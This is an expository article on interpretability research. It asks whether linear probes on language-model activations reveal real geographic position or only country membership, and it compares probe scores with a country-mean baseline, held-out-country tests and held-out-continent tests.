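# Do Language Models Encode Where Places Are, or Only Which Country They Are In?

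## What a decoded map is, and how country labels alone could produce one

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Most research on language models and geography uses text-only models, which receive no maps, photographs or satellite images but can still answer many questions about where things are. Researchers have asked what information about a place's location such a model contains, and whether it amounts to anything like a map.

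The best-known answer comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained simple predictors to estimate latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. When plotted as points, the estimates form a recognisable map of the world.

A model that encoded only the country of each place could produce nearly the same map, because the predictor could supply each country's location and most of the variation in the world's coordinates lies between countries rather than inside them. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection against their own result. It is hard to dismiss because of what the method measures.

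### Activations, probes and R²

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. For a name such as "Los Angeles", Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activation at the last fragment, by which point the model has processed the whole name.

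None of these numbers has an obvious meaning on its own. Researchers therefore train a probe, a simple predictor that takes the activation as input and outputs a property such as longitude. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Ridge regression, the usual way to find the weights, has a one-line solution:

ŵ = argmin ‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

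Here A is a table with one row of activations per place, y is the list of true longitudes, and w is the list of weights. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the true longitudes. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in its training data. λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second set of weights, fitted the same way, predicts latitude.

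Researchers then score the probe on places that it did not train on. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect. A score of 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean longitude every time, and a negative score means they are worse.

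A high R² means that a linear formula can recover the property from the activation, but not necessarily that the model has organised its activations by location. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They took random points in a square, passed them through a fixed set of random wave functions, and fed the result to a small neural network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the points' positions with an R² close to 1. The probe did about as well on a network that they had trained to output the positions, with a penalty on large weights. When they instead predicted the activations from the positions, position accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in the untrained network's activations and more than 99% in the trained network's.

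Their experiments used this simulation and vision models rather than language models, though the mathematical argument about random features is general. The reverse test is also demanding for place names, because an activation for "Marseille" presumably carries information about language, size, football and much else. Location could be a small part of that activation and still be real.

In *Position*, a paper against inflated claims about artificial general intelligence, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) had earlier produced a rough world map, also from an untrained network. They fed the network data about places, including noisy versions of their coordinates, along with many columns of random numbers, and then decoded the map from its activations with a ridge probe. The noise had a spread of five degrees at most, so the inputs contained the locations almost exactly. A language model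 has to assemble whatever it holds about location from text, which makes the result weaker evidence against maps decoded from language models than it may seem. The experiment does show that a map-like plot is easy to obtain once the information is in the input, and country membership is information of that sort.

### Three readings of the same map

A successful probe is compatible with at least three accounts of what the model holds. Take the cities of Lyon, Marseille, Turin and Osaka.

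On the *unordered labels* reading, the model stores which region each place is in but nothing about how the regions relate in space. The activations for Lyon and Marseille share a marker for France, but that marker is no more similar to Italy's than to Japan's.

On the *arranged regions* reading, neighbouring countries have similar markers, so France's marker is closer to Italy's than to Japan's. But the activations contain no information about where Lyon and Marseille are within France.

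On the *position within regions* reading, the activation for Marseille also reflects that the city is in the south of France, and the activation for Lyon reflects that it is further north.

"Region" is deliberately broad here and can mean a continent, a country, a state or a district. A model might well encode how regions are arranged at one level but not at the next. Only the last of the three readings fits what most people mean by knowing where a place is, although arranged regions would already be a coarse map.

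### How a probe can draw the map by itself

The case for unordered labels rests on a construction that Gurnee and Tegmark described. Suppose that the activations of all places in a country share one direction, written v with the country's number, and that nothing else in them relates to location. Suppose too that these vectors have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two of them (multiply the matching entries, then add up) is close to 0.

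Now build a probe for longitude by adding up the country directions, each multiplied by the longitude ℓ of its country:

w = ℓ₁v₁ + ℓ₂v₂ + ℓ₃v₃ + …

To get a prediction for a place in country 2, take the dot product of its activation with w:

v₂·w = ℓ₁(v₂·v₁) + ℓ₂(v₂·v₂) + ℓ₃(v₂·v₃) + … ≈ ℓ₂

Every term except one is close to 0, leaving the longitude of country 2. The same happens for each country, so the probe puts every place at its country's centroid, the mean coordinates of the places in it. Ordinary training will find this probe. If the input is the same for all French places, the probe can give them only one longitude, and their average longitude has the smallest squared error.

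The result would be a world map with France and Japan in the right places, even though the model in this example has no information about where either country is. The geographic information comes from y, the list of true longitudes in the probe's training data.

Near-orthogonality simplifies the algebra but isn't required. As long as no country's direction is a weighted sum of the others, a probe's weights can be chosen to give each country any number. With roughly 250 countries and territories and at least 4,096 dimensions, the directions can easily meet this condition. A probe could fit international dialling codes, or each country's alphabetical rank, just as well as longitude.

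Testing on new places does little to distinguish the two readings if the probe has trained on other places in the same countries. With a random split of the data, a held-out French town will usually have hundreds of French neighbours in the training set, so the probe has already learned which coordinates go with France. To distinguish the readings, a whole country must be left out of training. Suppose the probe has trained on three countries with mean longitudes of 0, 50 and 100. Measured from the overall mean of 50, their weights are −50, 0 and 50. If a fourth country's direction is orthogonal to the other three, it adds nothing to the prediction, so the probe predicts the overall mean of 50 for all its places, wherever the country really is. If the regions are instead arranged relative to one another, the fourth country's direction might be half that of the second plus half that of the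 third, plus a component of its own. The probe then predicts 75, midway between those two countries.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models have something close to such country directions. The study extracted directions from four models in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families for membership at several levels, such as "part-of:Japan" and "part-of:Asia". It classified each place by the direction that had the largest dot product with the place's activation. For locations, this gave the correct parent 70% to 77% of the time, averaged over levels. The linear maps behind these directions came from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, while the test places were in Asia and Africa. The study kept only places whose parent region the model could already pick out in a multiple-choice question, so the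 figures cover only geography that the models had learned.

However, membership directions of this kind need not be orthogonal. Orthogonality is usually expected because of superposition, the theory that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and keeps the overlap between them small because overlap acts as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this theory is incomplete for features that tend to occur together. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct records of which words appeared in stretches of Wikipedia text. Under strong compression, related words formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle. Overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is useful because the presence of one makes the other more likely.

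Neighbouring countries often appear in the same texts. If countries behave like months, those that appear together would have overlapping directions. That would be a reason to expect country labels to be arranged by region rather than unordered, even without evidence from a decoded map. The overlap alone would not give a model any position inside a country.

### How much of the score the country accounts for

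The construction shows that country labels could produce a map. How good a score they could produce depends on how spread out countries are compared with the distances between them, and there is an exact way to express this. For any set of places in countries, the total variation in longitude splits into two parts:

total = between countries + within countries

The between-country part of the variance in longitude measures how far each place's country mean lies from the overall mean. The within-country part measures how far each place lies from its own country's mean. The between-country share, η², is the between-country part divided by the total. Barenholtz (2026) calculated in *World Properties without World Models* that η² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude in the dataset behind the Llama-2 map.

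This share, η², is also the R² of a baseline called the country-mean predictor, which uses no language model. It takes each place's true country and outputs that country's centroid, so its errors are exactly the within-country variation. When the centroids come from training places and the score from test places, R² and η² are very nearly equal.

A small example shows how this affects comparisons. Three countries have two places each: country A at longitudes −10 and 10, country B at 40 and 60, and country C at 90 and 110. One predictor outputs each country's mean longitude. The other gets the spacing inside each country exactly right but puts country A 20 degrees too far east and country C 20 degrees too far west.

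| Place | True longitude | Country-mean predictor | Correct inside countries, A and C shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, west | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| A, east | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B, west | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B, east | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| C, west | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| C, east | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| **R²** | | **0.943** | **0.849** |

The overall mean is 50, and the squared distances from it add up to 10,600. The country-mean predictor is off by 10 degrees six times, for a squared error of 600 and an R² of 1 − 600/10,600, or 0.943. The other predictor puts all six places in the correct order from west to east, which the country-mean predictor cannot do. But it is off by 20 degrees four times, so its squared error is 1,600 and its R² is only 0.849.

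R² therefore depends mostly on getting the country right. In this example, adding perfect information about position inside countries to a predictor that uses only the country means would raise R² by at most 0.057. Even a predictor that had the right country means but swapped east and west inside every country would still score 0.774.

The within-country correlation ignores differences between countries altogether. It is the correlation between true and predicted longitudes after subtracting each country's mean true longitude from the true values and its mean prediction from the predictions. The predictor with two misplaced countries gets 1, and the one that swaps east and west gets −1. The country-mean predictor's predictions have no variation left after the subtraction, so Barenholtz scores it as 0.

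### Continents, countries and states

The same problem arises at every scale. If countries A and B are on one continent and C is on another, a predictor that outputs only the continent's mean longitude (25 for the first, 100 for the second) gets an R² of 0.708. Adding the country label raises this to 0.943, and exact positions account for the remaining 0.057. Each level of labels has its own baseline, so a model's score is evidence that it encodes where places are only to the extent that it beats the baseline for the finest labels it might plausibly encode.

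Correlations within a region need the same caution. In the example, the country-mean predictor has a within-continent correlation of 0.90, even though it predicts only two distinct points on one continent and one on the other. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a predictor has detailed information about position on each continent. Similarly, a model that stored each place's state or province, but not its location within it, would show a positive within-country correlation, at least in large countries.

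The country-mean predictor is therefore only the first of a family of baselines. For the United States, the natural baseline predicts the centroid of the state each place is in, and for a city it might use the borough or neighbourhood. Gurnee and Tegmark accepted that tests which leave out whole countries do not fully settle the question, since a model could have a hierarchy of membership features that cuts across national borders. They conjectured something similar themselves, that models hold a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent each place as a combination of the nearest points at each scale.

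As labels get finer, the difference between labels and coordinates becomes one of degree. A model with a separate label for every neighbourhood in the world could locate a school to within a kilometre or so, and coordinates would add little. Researchers who claim that a model encodes position should still state at which geographic level the claim holds and which labels would not be enough to explain their results.

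### Earlier maps from text

Long before Llama-2, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, mapped 50 large American cities from newspaper text. They used mid-1990s samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, each three to five million words long. Latent semantic analysis counts how often each word appears in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. They used these vectors to compute the similarity of every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane with similar ones close together.

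The two axes of that plane had correlations of 0.29 to 0.61 with real longitude and latitude, depending on the newspaper. This is a weak map. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet of paper, and their average placements correlated with the real coordinates at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude.

In one respect, however, the 2009 evidence is better than that from a probe, because Louwerse and Zwaan built the map without coordinates. They used the true locations only at the end, to check the result, so any geography in the map had to come from the text. But similarities alone cannot distinguish north from south or east from west, and a mirror image of the country would have fitted equally well.

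Louwerse and Zwaan had already raised the worry about labels. Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city followed by its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar simply because both appear next to "Tennessee". To check, they used a collection of short word sequences drawn from a trillion words of text and counted how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, similar to the lower results from the newspapers. This rules out the newspaper format as the whole explanation, but the state could still explain the results, since writers may list cities together because they are in the same state.

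*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) applied probes to two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2, all tiny by present standards. It also tested Word2Vec, a static embedding that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The data covered 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The probes' average errors were mostly between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates were typically off by 7,000 to 8,000 kilometres for cities, so the models did contain some geography, but Liétard and colleagues judged it accurate only at the level of continents. Word2Vec did about as well as the language models, and often better.

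Their results on borders look more impressive. A small nonlinear classifier used the representations of two countries to predict whether they share a border, and it was right 81% to 87% of the time. With shuffled answers, accuracy fell to 49% to 52%. This seems to favour arranged regions, since unordered labels would contain no information about which countries share a border.

But continents may explain much of it. Countries that share a border are nearly always on the same continent. If the researchers drew the other pairs at random, roughly four in five would span two continents. A classifier given only each country's continent would then be right close to 90% of the time, about as often as the best model.

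## The Llama-2 world map, tested on countries and continents left out

The largest model in the 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues had about 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their dataset had about eleven times as many places as the earlier study had cities, and their probes were far more accurate. They also left whole countries out of the probes' training data to test whether the geographic information came from the model or the probe.

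### The dataset and the scores

The names and coordinates came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They cover towns and cities, natural features such as lakes and islands, and structures such as cathedrals and railway stations. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020, since a language model would be less likely to know it. Because the articles are in English, the dataset over-represents the English-speaking world, and it includes many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country.

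Some of the names contain part of the answer. About a quarter originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Many would be ambiguous without it, so Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, giving "Iowa's Dallas County". The probe then reads the activation at "County" rather than at "Iowa", but the model has already processed "Iowa" by that point.

They trained a separate ridge probe on each layer. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the way through each model, the scores on held-out places were:

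| Llama-2 model | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| 13B | 0.896 | 0.916 |
| 70B | 0.911 | 0.926 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, can combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot, yet it raised R² by at most 0.02 over the linear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent location linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can decode. But a model that encoded only which country each place is in would give the same result, since a linear probe can put each country at its centroid.

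Putting a question about latitude and longitude before a place's name made almost no difference to the 70B model's score, but putting ten random word fragments there lowered it considerably.

Part of the score doesn't need a language model at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors on nothing but the spelling of the same names, by counting every run of two to four characters. Spelling says a lot about language, and language says a lot about location: a name ending in "grad" is probably in eastern Europe. The best of these predictors reached an R² of 0.61. Garg then calculated how much of the remaining variance the Llama-2 probes account for:

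share recovered = (R² of probe − R² of spelling) / (1 − R² of spelling)

This comes to 70% for the 7B model and 77% for the 70B model, so the models clearly contribute something beyond the letters. That contribution need not be position, because the country-mean predictor would recover about 91% by the same formula.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found that R² on the same dataset rises steadily with model size, from 0.34 at 14 million parameters to 0.75 at 2.8 billion. This doesn't by itself show that larger models encode position more finely, because all of these scores are well below the roughly 0.96 that country labels alone could reach. The whole rise could come from assigning more places to the right country. Another of their results mildly supports this explanation. Errors were smaller in countries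 whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text, but a place's own population had no relation to its error.

Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check whether this explained the rise in scores, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This check is limited because the copy gives a linear probe no new information. Barenholtz ran a more informative one, compressing each activation from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, the largest model in that range, to 300 numbers. R² fell by no more than 0.02 for either model, so the extra dimensions do not explain the high scores.

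### Leaving out one country at a time

For each country, Gurnee and Tegmark trained a new probe only on places outside it, then used the probe to predict the coordinates of places inside it.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored these predictions by proximity error. A place's proximity error is the fraction of all predictions that fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. If 71 of every 1,000 predictions are closer to the real Lyon than the prediction for Lyon is, Lyon's proximity error is 0.071. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. They preferred this measure to an error in kilometres because being 500 kilometres off matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

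| Llama-2 model | Country in the training data | Country left out |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| 13B | 0.068 | 0.156 |
| 70B | 0.071 | 0.164 |

Leaving a country out more than doubled the error, but the result was still far better than random. The 70B model did no better than the 13B model on this test, even though it had a higher R² on the ordinary split.

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predicted centre of each left-out country. It generally lay in the right direction from the mean of the training data, but in the wrong place. They concluded that the model's own features reflect the relative positions of countries, and that the probe memorises how to convert these features into degrees. They called this "weak evidence", since membership features at other levels could also explain it.

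The comparison with 0.5 makes the result look stronger than it is. A probe that has learned nothing about a left-out country could simply put all its places at the mean of the training data, which in this dataset lies somewhere in North Africa. For a town in Nigeria, that guess would be roughly 2,000 kilometres off. But only about 7% of the places are in Africa, so very few could be closer to the town than the guess, and the proximity error would be below 0.1. The published figures are averages over countries, and Africa has more than fifty of them, so guessing the mean would score well below 0.5 on average, and the models need to beat that lower average.

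The directions don't have this problem. A probe that put every left-out country at the mean would show no direction at all.

### Why a left-out country lands in the right direction

The plotted directions are good evidence against the simplest form of the unordered-labels reading, which predicts exactly that failure because it assumes the model has a marker for each country and no other information about location.

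But the training data still contains places similar to those in a left-out country. Barenholtz points out that places in one region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. With Austria left out, the data still includes German place names from Germany and Switzerland, as well as the Swiss Alps. Spelling alone would help locate a left-out country. Many Peruvian names look like Bolivian or Chilean ones, so even Garg's spelling predictor might place a left-out Peru towards South America.

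Unordered labels at two levels, country and continent, are enough to produce the published pattern. Suppose each place's activation is the sum of a country direction and a continent direction, and that all these directions have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The training data has two western countries at longitudes −70 and −50 and two eastern ones at 50 and 70, so the mean longitude is 0.

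For the western continent, the probe needs a continent weight c and two country weights, a₁ and a₂, such that:

c + a₁ = −70 and c + a₂ = −50

Many combinations satisfy this. The ridge penalty favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is:

c = (−70 − 50)/3 = −40, a₁ = −30, a₂ = −10

Suppose the probe is now given a third western country, at longitude −60, that it has not trained on. The country's own marker has no weight, so the prediction comes entirely from the continent marker and is −40, two-thirds of the way from the mean to the true longitude. With n training countries on a continent, the prediction goes n/(n + 1) of the way from the mean to their average, or less if the continent marker is weaker than the country markers.

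The same probe would also predict −40 for a left-out western country whether it was at −90 or −30. But if the model's markers for countries were arranged by which ones are near each other, the probe could place Portugal west of Poland even with both left out. An angle measured from the mean of the whole world is a poor test of this, because it depends mostly on which continent a country is on. A better test would compare left-out countries with others on the same continent.

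Similarity between countries could also be cultural rather than spatial. In text, Portugal resembles Brazil as well as Spain. Location predictions based on shared language would be roughly right where neighbours speak related languages and badly wrong where they don't. A model with such similarities would arrange regions in a way that only partly matches geography.

The left-out-country plot compares each country's predicted centre with its true centre, so it does not measure position within regions. A model that placed every French city in the correct order could produce the same centre as one that placed Lyon and Marseille at the same point.

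Gurnee and Tegmark ran two further checks that leave the same ambiguity. In one, they left out a type of place instead of a country, for example by training the probe without natural features such as lakes and then testing it on them. The 70B model's proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe appears to use the same features for lakes and cities, but a country marker, such as one for Finland, would serve for both. In the other check, they compressed the activations to the few directions along which they vary most. The probe needed fewer directions to predict the order of places accurately than to reach a good R². This suggests coarse location is a prominent feature of the activations, but markers for continents and a few large countries could have the same effect, since these account for so many of the places.

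### Using four places instead of thousands

A probe with tens of thousands of training examples can learn where every country is, which a probe with only four examples cannot do. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) applies a method with similarly few examples to embedding models, which are related to chat models but turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison.

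Their method starts from pairs of places that lie far apart on the scale of interest, such as an eastern and a western landmark. Subtracting one vector from the other gives an axis. With two pairs, (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂), the axis is:

d = (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂)

Every other place gets a score from the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. Feuerstein and colleagues applied this method to the names of well-known sites, such as Stonehenge and Machu Picchu, using a Google embedding model. The scores correlated with true longitude at 0.94 and with true latitude at 0.80.

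This is better evidence against unordered labels than the left-out countries provide. If country markers were orthogonal and nothing else related to location, sites outside the countries of the four examples would all score near 0, in no particular order. The vectors must therefore already contain some geographic arrangement. It could still be coarse, because getting the continents in the right order would be enough for a high correlation. The researchers also picked famous sites, and an embedding model's output isn't the same as an activation inside Llama-2.

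### Leaving out a whole continent

If a left-out country's approximate location comes from the other countries on its continent, leaving out the whole continent should make the predictions much worse. Barenholtz tested this on Llama-2-7B with Gurnee and Tegmark's places, leaving out each of five continents in turn. R² over the pooled predictions was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the same places were split at random.

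The table shows median errors in degrees. The last column gives a rough estimate of the longitude error from always guessing the mean longitude of the remaining places. It assumes that each continent's places are centred at 90° W for the Americas, 10° E for Europe, 90° E for Asia, 145° E for Oceania and 20° E for Africa.

| Continent left out | Places | Latitude error | Longitude error | Centre to mean of the rest, longitude |
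|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 9,953 | 26.6 | 152.5 | about 145 |
| Europe | 9,614 | 34.4 | 23.6 | about 5 |
| Asia | 7,104 | 6.5 | 70.3 | about 100 |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 54.4 | 147.8 | about 150 |
| Africa | 2,406 | 19.5 | 16.9 | about 10 |

With the Americas left out, the probe put the typical American place at around 60° E, the longitude of the Ural Mountains and close to where a blind guess would put it. Longitude errors were small for Africa and Europe, but a blind guess would also do well there because the mean of the other continents is nearby. Only for Asia was the probe clearly better than the blind guess on longitude, and even there its predictions moved only part of the way from the blind guess to the true longitude.

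Even a blind guess would get a negative R² here. R² compares the predictions with the mean of all the places, which a probe trained without the Americas can't know. Leaving out a continent with n of the N places multiplies the distance from the mean to that continent's centre by N/(N − n), which is 1.44 for the Americas. With the rough centres above, guessing the training mean every time would give a pooled R² of about −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2-7B's −0.64 therefore means that the probe had learned almost nothing that carried over to a new continent's longitude, not that it was systematically wrong.

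Some of this failure may be due to extrapolation. With the Americas left out, hardly any of the remaining places are further west than Iceland, so the probe has to predict longitudes beyond nearly everything in its training data. Barenholtz makes this point about a parallel experiment, which predicted when historical figures died. With a block of years left out, Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 years for people who died between 1600 and 1814, about the same as with random splits. The error rose to 337 years for the latest block and 509 for the earliest, because the probe had training data on only one side of each. Feuerstein and colleagues similarly found that their axes could order news articles by date between the example dates but became unreliable outside them.

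The need to extrapolate explains a linear probe's errors less well than it explains those of most predictors, though, because a straight line fitted to half of a range continues correctly into the other half if the underlying relation is straight. If Llama-2 had one direction along which longitude increased steadily from Alaska to New Zealand, and the probe had found it, leaving out the Americas would have made the predictions only slightly worse. Either no such direction exists or the probe did not find it. The second possibility is realistic, because the probe could also fit the training data well using markers for the remaining countries and continents, and the ridge penalty favors small weights regardless of what they represent.

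Some failures also involve no extrapolation. When Asia was left out, the training data still had longitudes on both sides of it, from Europe and Oceania, yet the median error was 70 degrees. When Oceania was left out, the data still included Chile, Argentina and South Africa, which are at about the same latitudes as Australia and New Zealand. The latitude error was still 54 degrees, enough to move a typical Australian city into the northern hemisphere.

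Language may be part of the reason. For Oceania, Pythia-2.8B had a median longitude error of 181 degrees, about 30 degrees more than a blind guess. That corresponds to a prediction in the middle of the Atlantic, between Britain and the United States, where we would expect the probe to put Australian places if it relied on their resemblance to other English-speaking places.

The results on left-out continents are therefore hard to reconcile with a single coordinate system for the whole world, at least one that a probe trained this way can find. They are consistent with arranged regions, because if each country's marker resembles those of its neighbours, leaving out a continent removes nearly all the neighbours a probe could use. Nested labels would also produce this failure. The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, so a bigger model might do better, although the 70B model's result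 on left-out countries gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

### From a flat map to a globe

An error of 181 degrees is possible because these probes treat longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180. On a globe, no two places are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart. Samoa and Fiji are neighbours in the Pacific, but they are at opposite ends of the probes' scale.

Feuerstein and colleagues looked for signs that embedding models represent longitude as a circle. They took well-known cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and divided the world into three arcs, one of which crossed the Pacific from Tokyo to Manhattan. Their axis for that arc ordered the cities well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. However, the text for each city included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so much of the order could have come from the country names. They call the result suggestive,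 which seems right.

A simpler solution is to predict points in three dimensions. On a globe with a radius of 1, a place at latitude φ and longitude λ has the coordinates:

x = cos φ · cos λ, y = cos φ · sin λ, z = sin φ

In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later model from Meta. The probes predicted x, y and z coordinates, which, unlike longitude, have no break in the Pacific. The places again came from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset. For a random fifth of them, held out from training, the predicted locations were on average 535 miles from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. When plotted, the predictions form a recognisable globe.

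Probes of this kind can't show whether models use a globe rather than an atlas, which is the post's question. They could produce a globe as easily as a flat map from country labels alone, and with a random split the probes had trained on other places in nearly all the same countries as the test places. One reader commented that very simple models would probably give a similar result, just from which place names tend to appear near each other in text.

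The post also left out about 7,000 of the roughly 40,000 places because the model had answered incorrectly when asked which country they were in. This is a sensible way to remove places the model doesn't know, but it also means the model could name the country of every remaining place, which is when a map made only from country labels would look most accurate. For scale, the post compares the 535-mile error to the distance from Paris to Berlin and to two distances within a single country, Los Angeles to Portland and Mumbai to New Delhi.

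## Comparing the map with a predictor that knows only the country

Leaving out countries and continents tests how well a probe predicts locations in regions missing from its training data. The published Llama-2 map comes from the ordinary split, where the training data includes places from nearly every country. On that split, Barenholtz compared the probe's predictions with those of the country-mean predictor, then measured how well the probe orders places within each country.

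### The places, the models and the choice of layer

Barenholtz used the same places as Gurnee and Tegmark, with the same split into training and test sets. Godey and colleagues, who also used this split, report that the test set contains 20% of the places. Barenholtz gave Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B only the name of each place and recorded the activation at the name's last fragment at ten depths, from layer 0 to layer 32. Layer 0 is a fixed vector for that fragment alone. Pythia splits 97% of the names into more than one fragment, typically three, so for most places it has to combine the fragments in later layers.

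Some layers will do well on any particular test set by luck, so picking the best of ten layers by test score would exaggerate the models' accuracy. Barenholtz therefore used only the training places to choose the layer, fitting a probe at each layer on 80% of them and scoring it on the other 20%. After refitting the best layer's probe on all the training places, Barenholtz ran it once on the test places. Layer 24 scored best for both models. Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.88 for both latitude and longitude, close to the 0.881 that Gurnee and Tegmark got from an earlier layer.

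For comparison, Barenholtz ran the same ridge probes on three static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. "Perth", for example, has the same vector whether the city is in Scotland or Australia. GloVe was trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news, Word2Vec on about 100 billion words of Google News, and fastText on Wikipedia and news text. Each vector has 300 numbers, and the vector for a name with several words is the average of the vectors for those words, so "Caspian Sea" is halfway between "Caspian" and "sea". About 15% of the places have no word in GloVe's vocabulary, so the GloVe comparison excludes them.

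### Sorting into countries and order inside them

The table sets the scores of the two language models and GloVe beside those of the country-mean predictor.

| Predictor | R², latitude | R², longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude | Within-country correlation, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-mean predictor | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
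| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A predictor that knows only a place's country beats Llama-2-7B by 0.08 on latitude and 0.09 on longitude. It would also beat the 70B model's score of 0.911.

The correlations are more informative. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line could account for, so Llama-2-7B's predictions account for about 12% of the within-country variation in latitude and 5% in longitude. For Pythia-2.8B the figures are 4% and just over 1%, and for GloVe they are well under 1%.

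Most of Llama-2's advantage over GloVe must therefore come from putting places in or near the right country. Its R² for latitude is 0.41 higher than GloVe's, while a map that puts every place at its country's mean position could gain only 0.04 from perfect positions within countries. Barenholtz also concludes that the models' advantage is mostly coarse sorting, which richer word associations should improve.

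The 0.35 is still above 0, and state or province labels may explain part of it. The largest countries dominate the result because the test places, which fall under 273 country labels (including territories), all go into a single correlation measured in degrees. Two towns in Luxembourg are less than a degree of latitude apart, while two in the United States can be more than 20 degrees apart. The probe can sometimes get the state from the name, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

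### Giving every place its country's average prediction

Barenholtz tests the probe's predictions about differences within countries by removing them. The test replaces the prediction for each place with the mean prediction for its country, so Lyon and Marseille both move to the average of Llama-2's predictions for France. Llama-2's R² rises from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. It would have fallen if the removed differences had been accurate.

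A short calculation shows why. Write y for a place's true latitude, p for its predicted latitude, and ȳ and p̄ for the means over all places in the same country. The squared error then splits into two parts:

Σ(p − y)² = Σ(p̄ − ȳ)² + Σ[(p − p̄) − (y − ȳ)]²

One part comes from putting whole countries in the wrong place, and the other from errors in how places deviate from their country's mean. The cross terms vanish because the deviations in each country add up to 0. Replacing p with p̄ leaves the country part unchanged and turns the other part into Σ(y − ȳ)², the true variation inside countries. Dividing by the total variance gives every term on the scale of R²:

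| Share of total variance | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2's error, 1 − R² | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Error after the replacement | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| True variation inside countries, 1 − η² | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Error in the country means | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2's original error inside countries | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last two rows follow from the others and are approximate because the published figures have only two decimals. Inside countries, Llama-2's error is more than twice what it would be if the probe gave every place in a country the same coordinates. The predictions must be spread roughly one and a half times as widely inside countries as the places themselves to produce this much error with correlations of 0.35 and 0.23.

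So most of the variation the replacement discards is noise, but some of it is signal. The same figures imply that, within a country, a place one degree further north gets a prediction about half a degree further north on average, and a place one degree further east gets one about 0.4 degrees further east. To make the best use of this signal, it would be better to shrink the deviations than to delete them, keeping about a quarter of each in latitude and a seventh in longitude. That would raise R² above the replacement's score by only about 0.005 for latitude and 0.002 for longitude.

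Some of the noise probably comes from errors about the country rather than about position within it. The calculation groups places by their true country, so if the probe mistakes the Scottish Perth for the Australian one, the error counts as an enormous deviation inside the United Kingdom. Similarly, a small Japanese town whose activation has only a weak marker for Japan would land between Japan and the middle of the map. Moving such places to their country's average prediction corrects these errors by using the true country, which the probe did not have. The rise from 0.88 to 0.93 therefore comes partly from removing bad local detail and partly from correcting the country.

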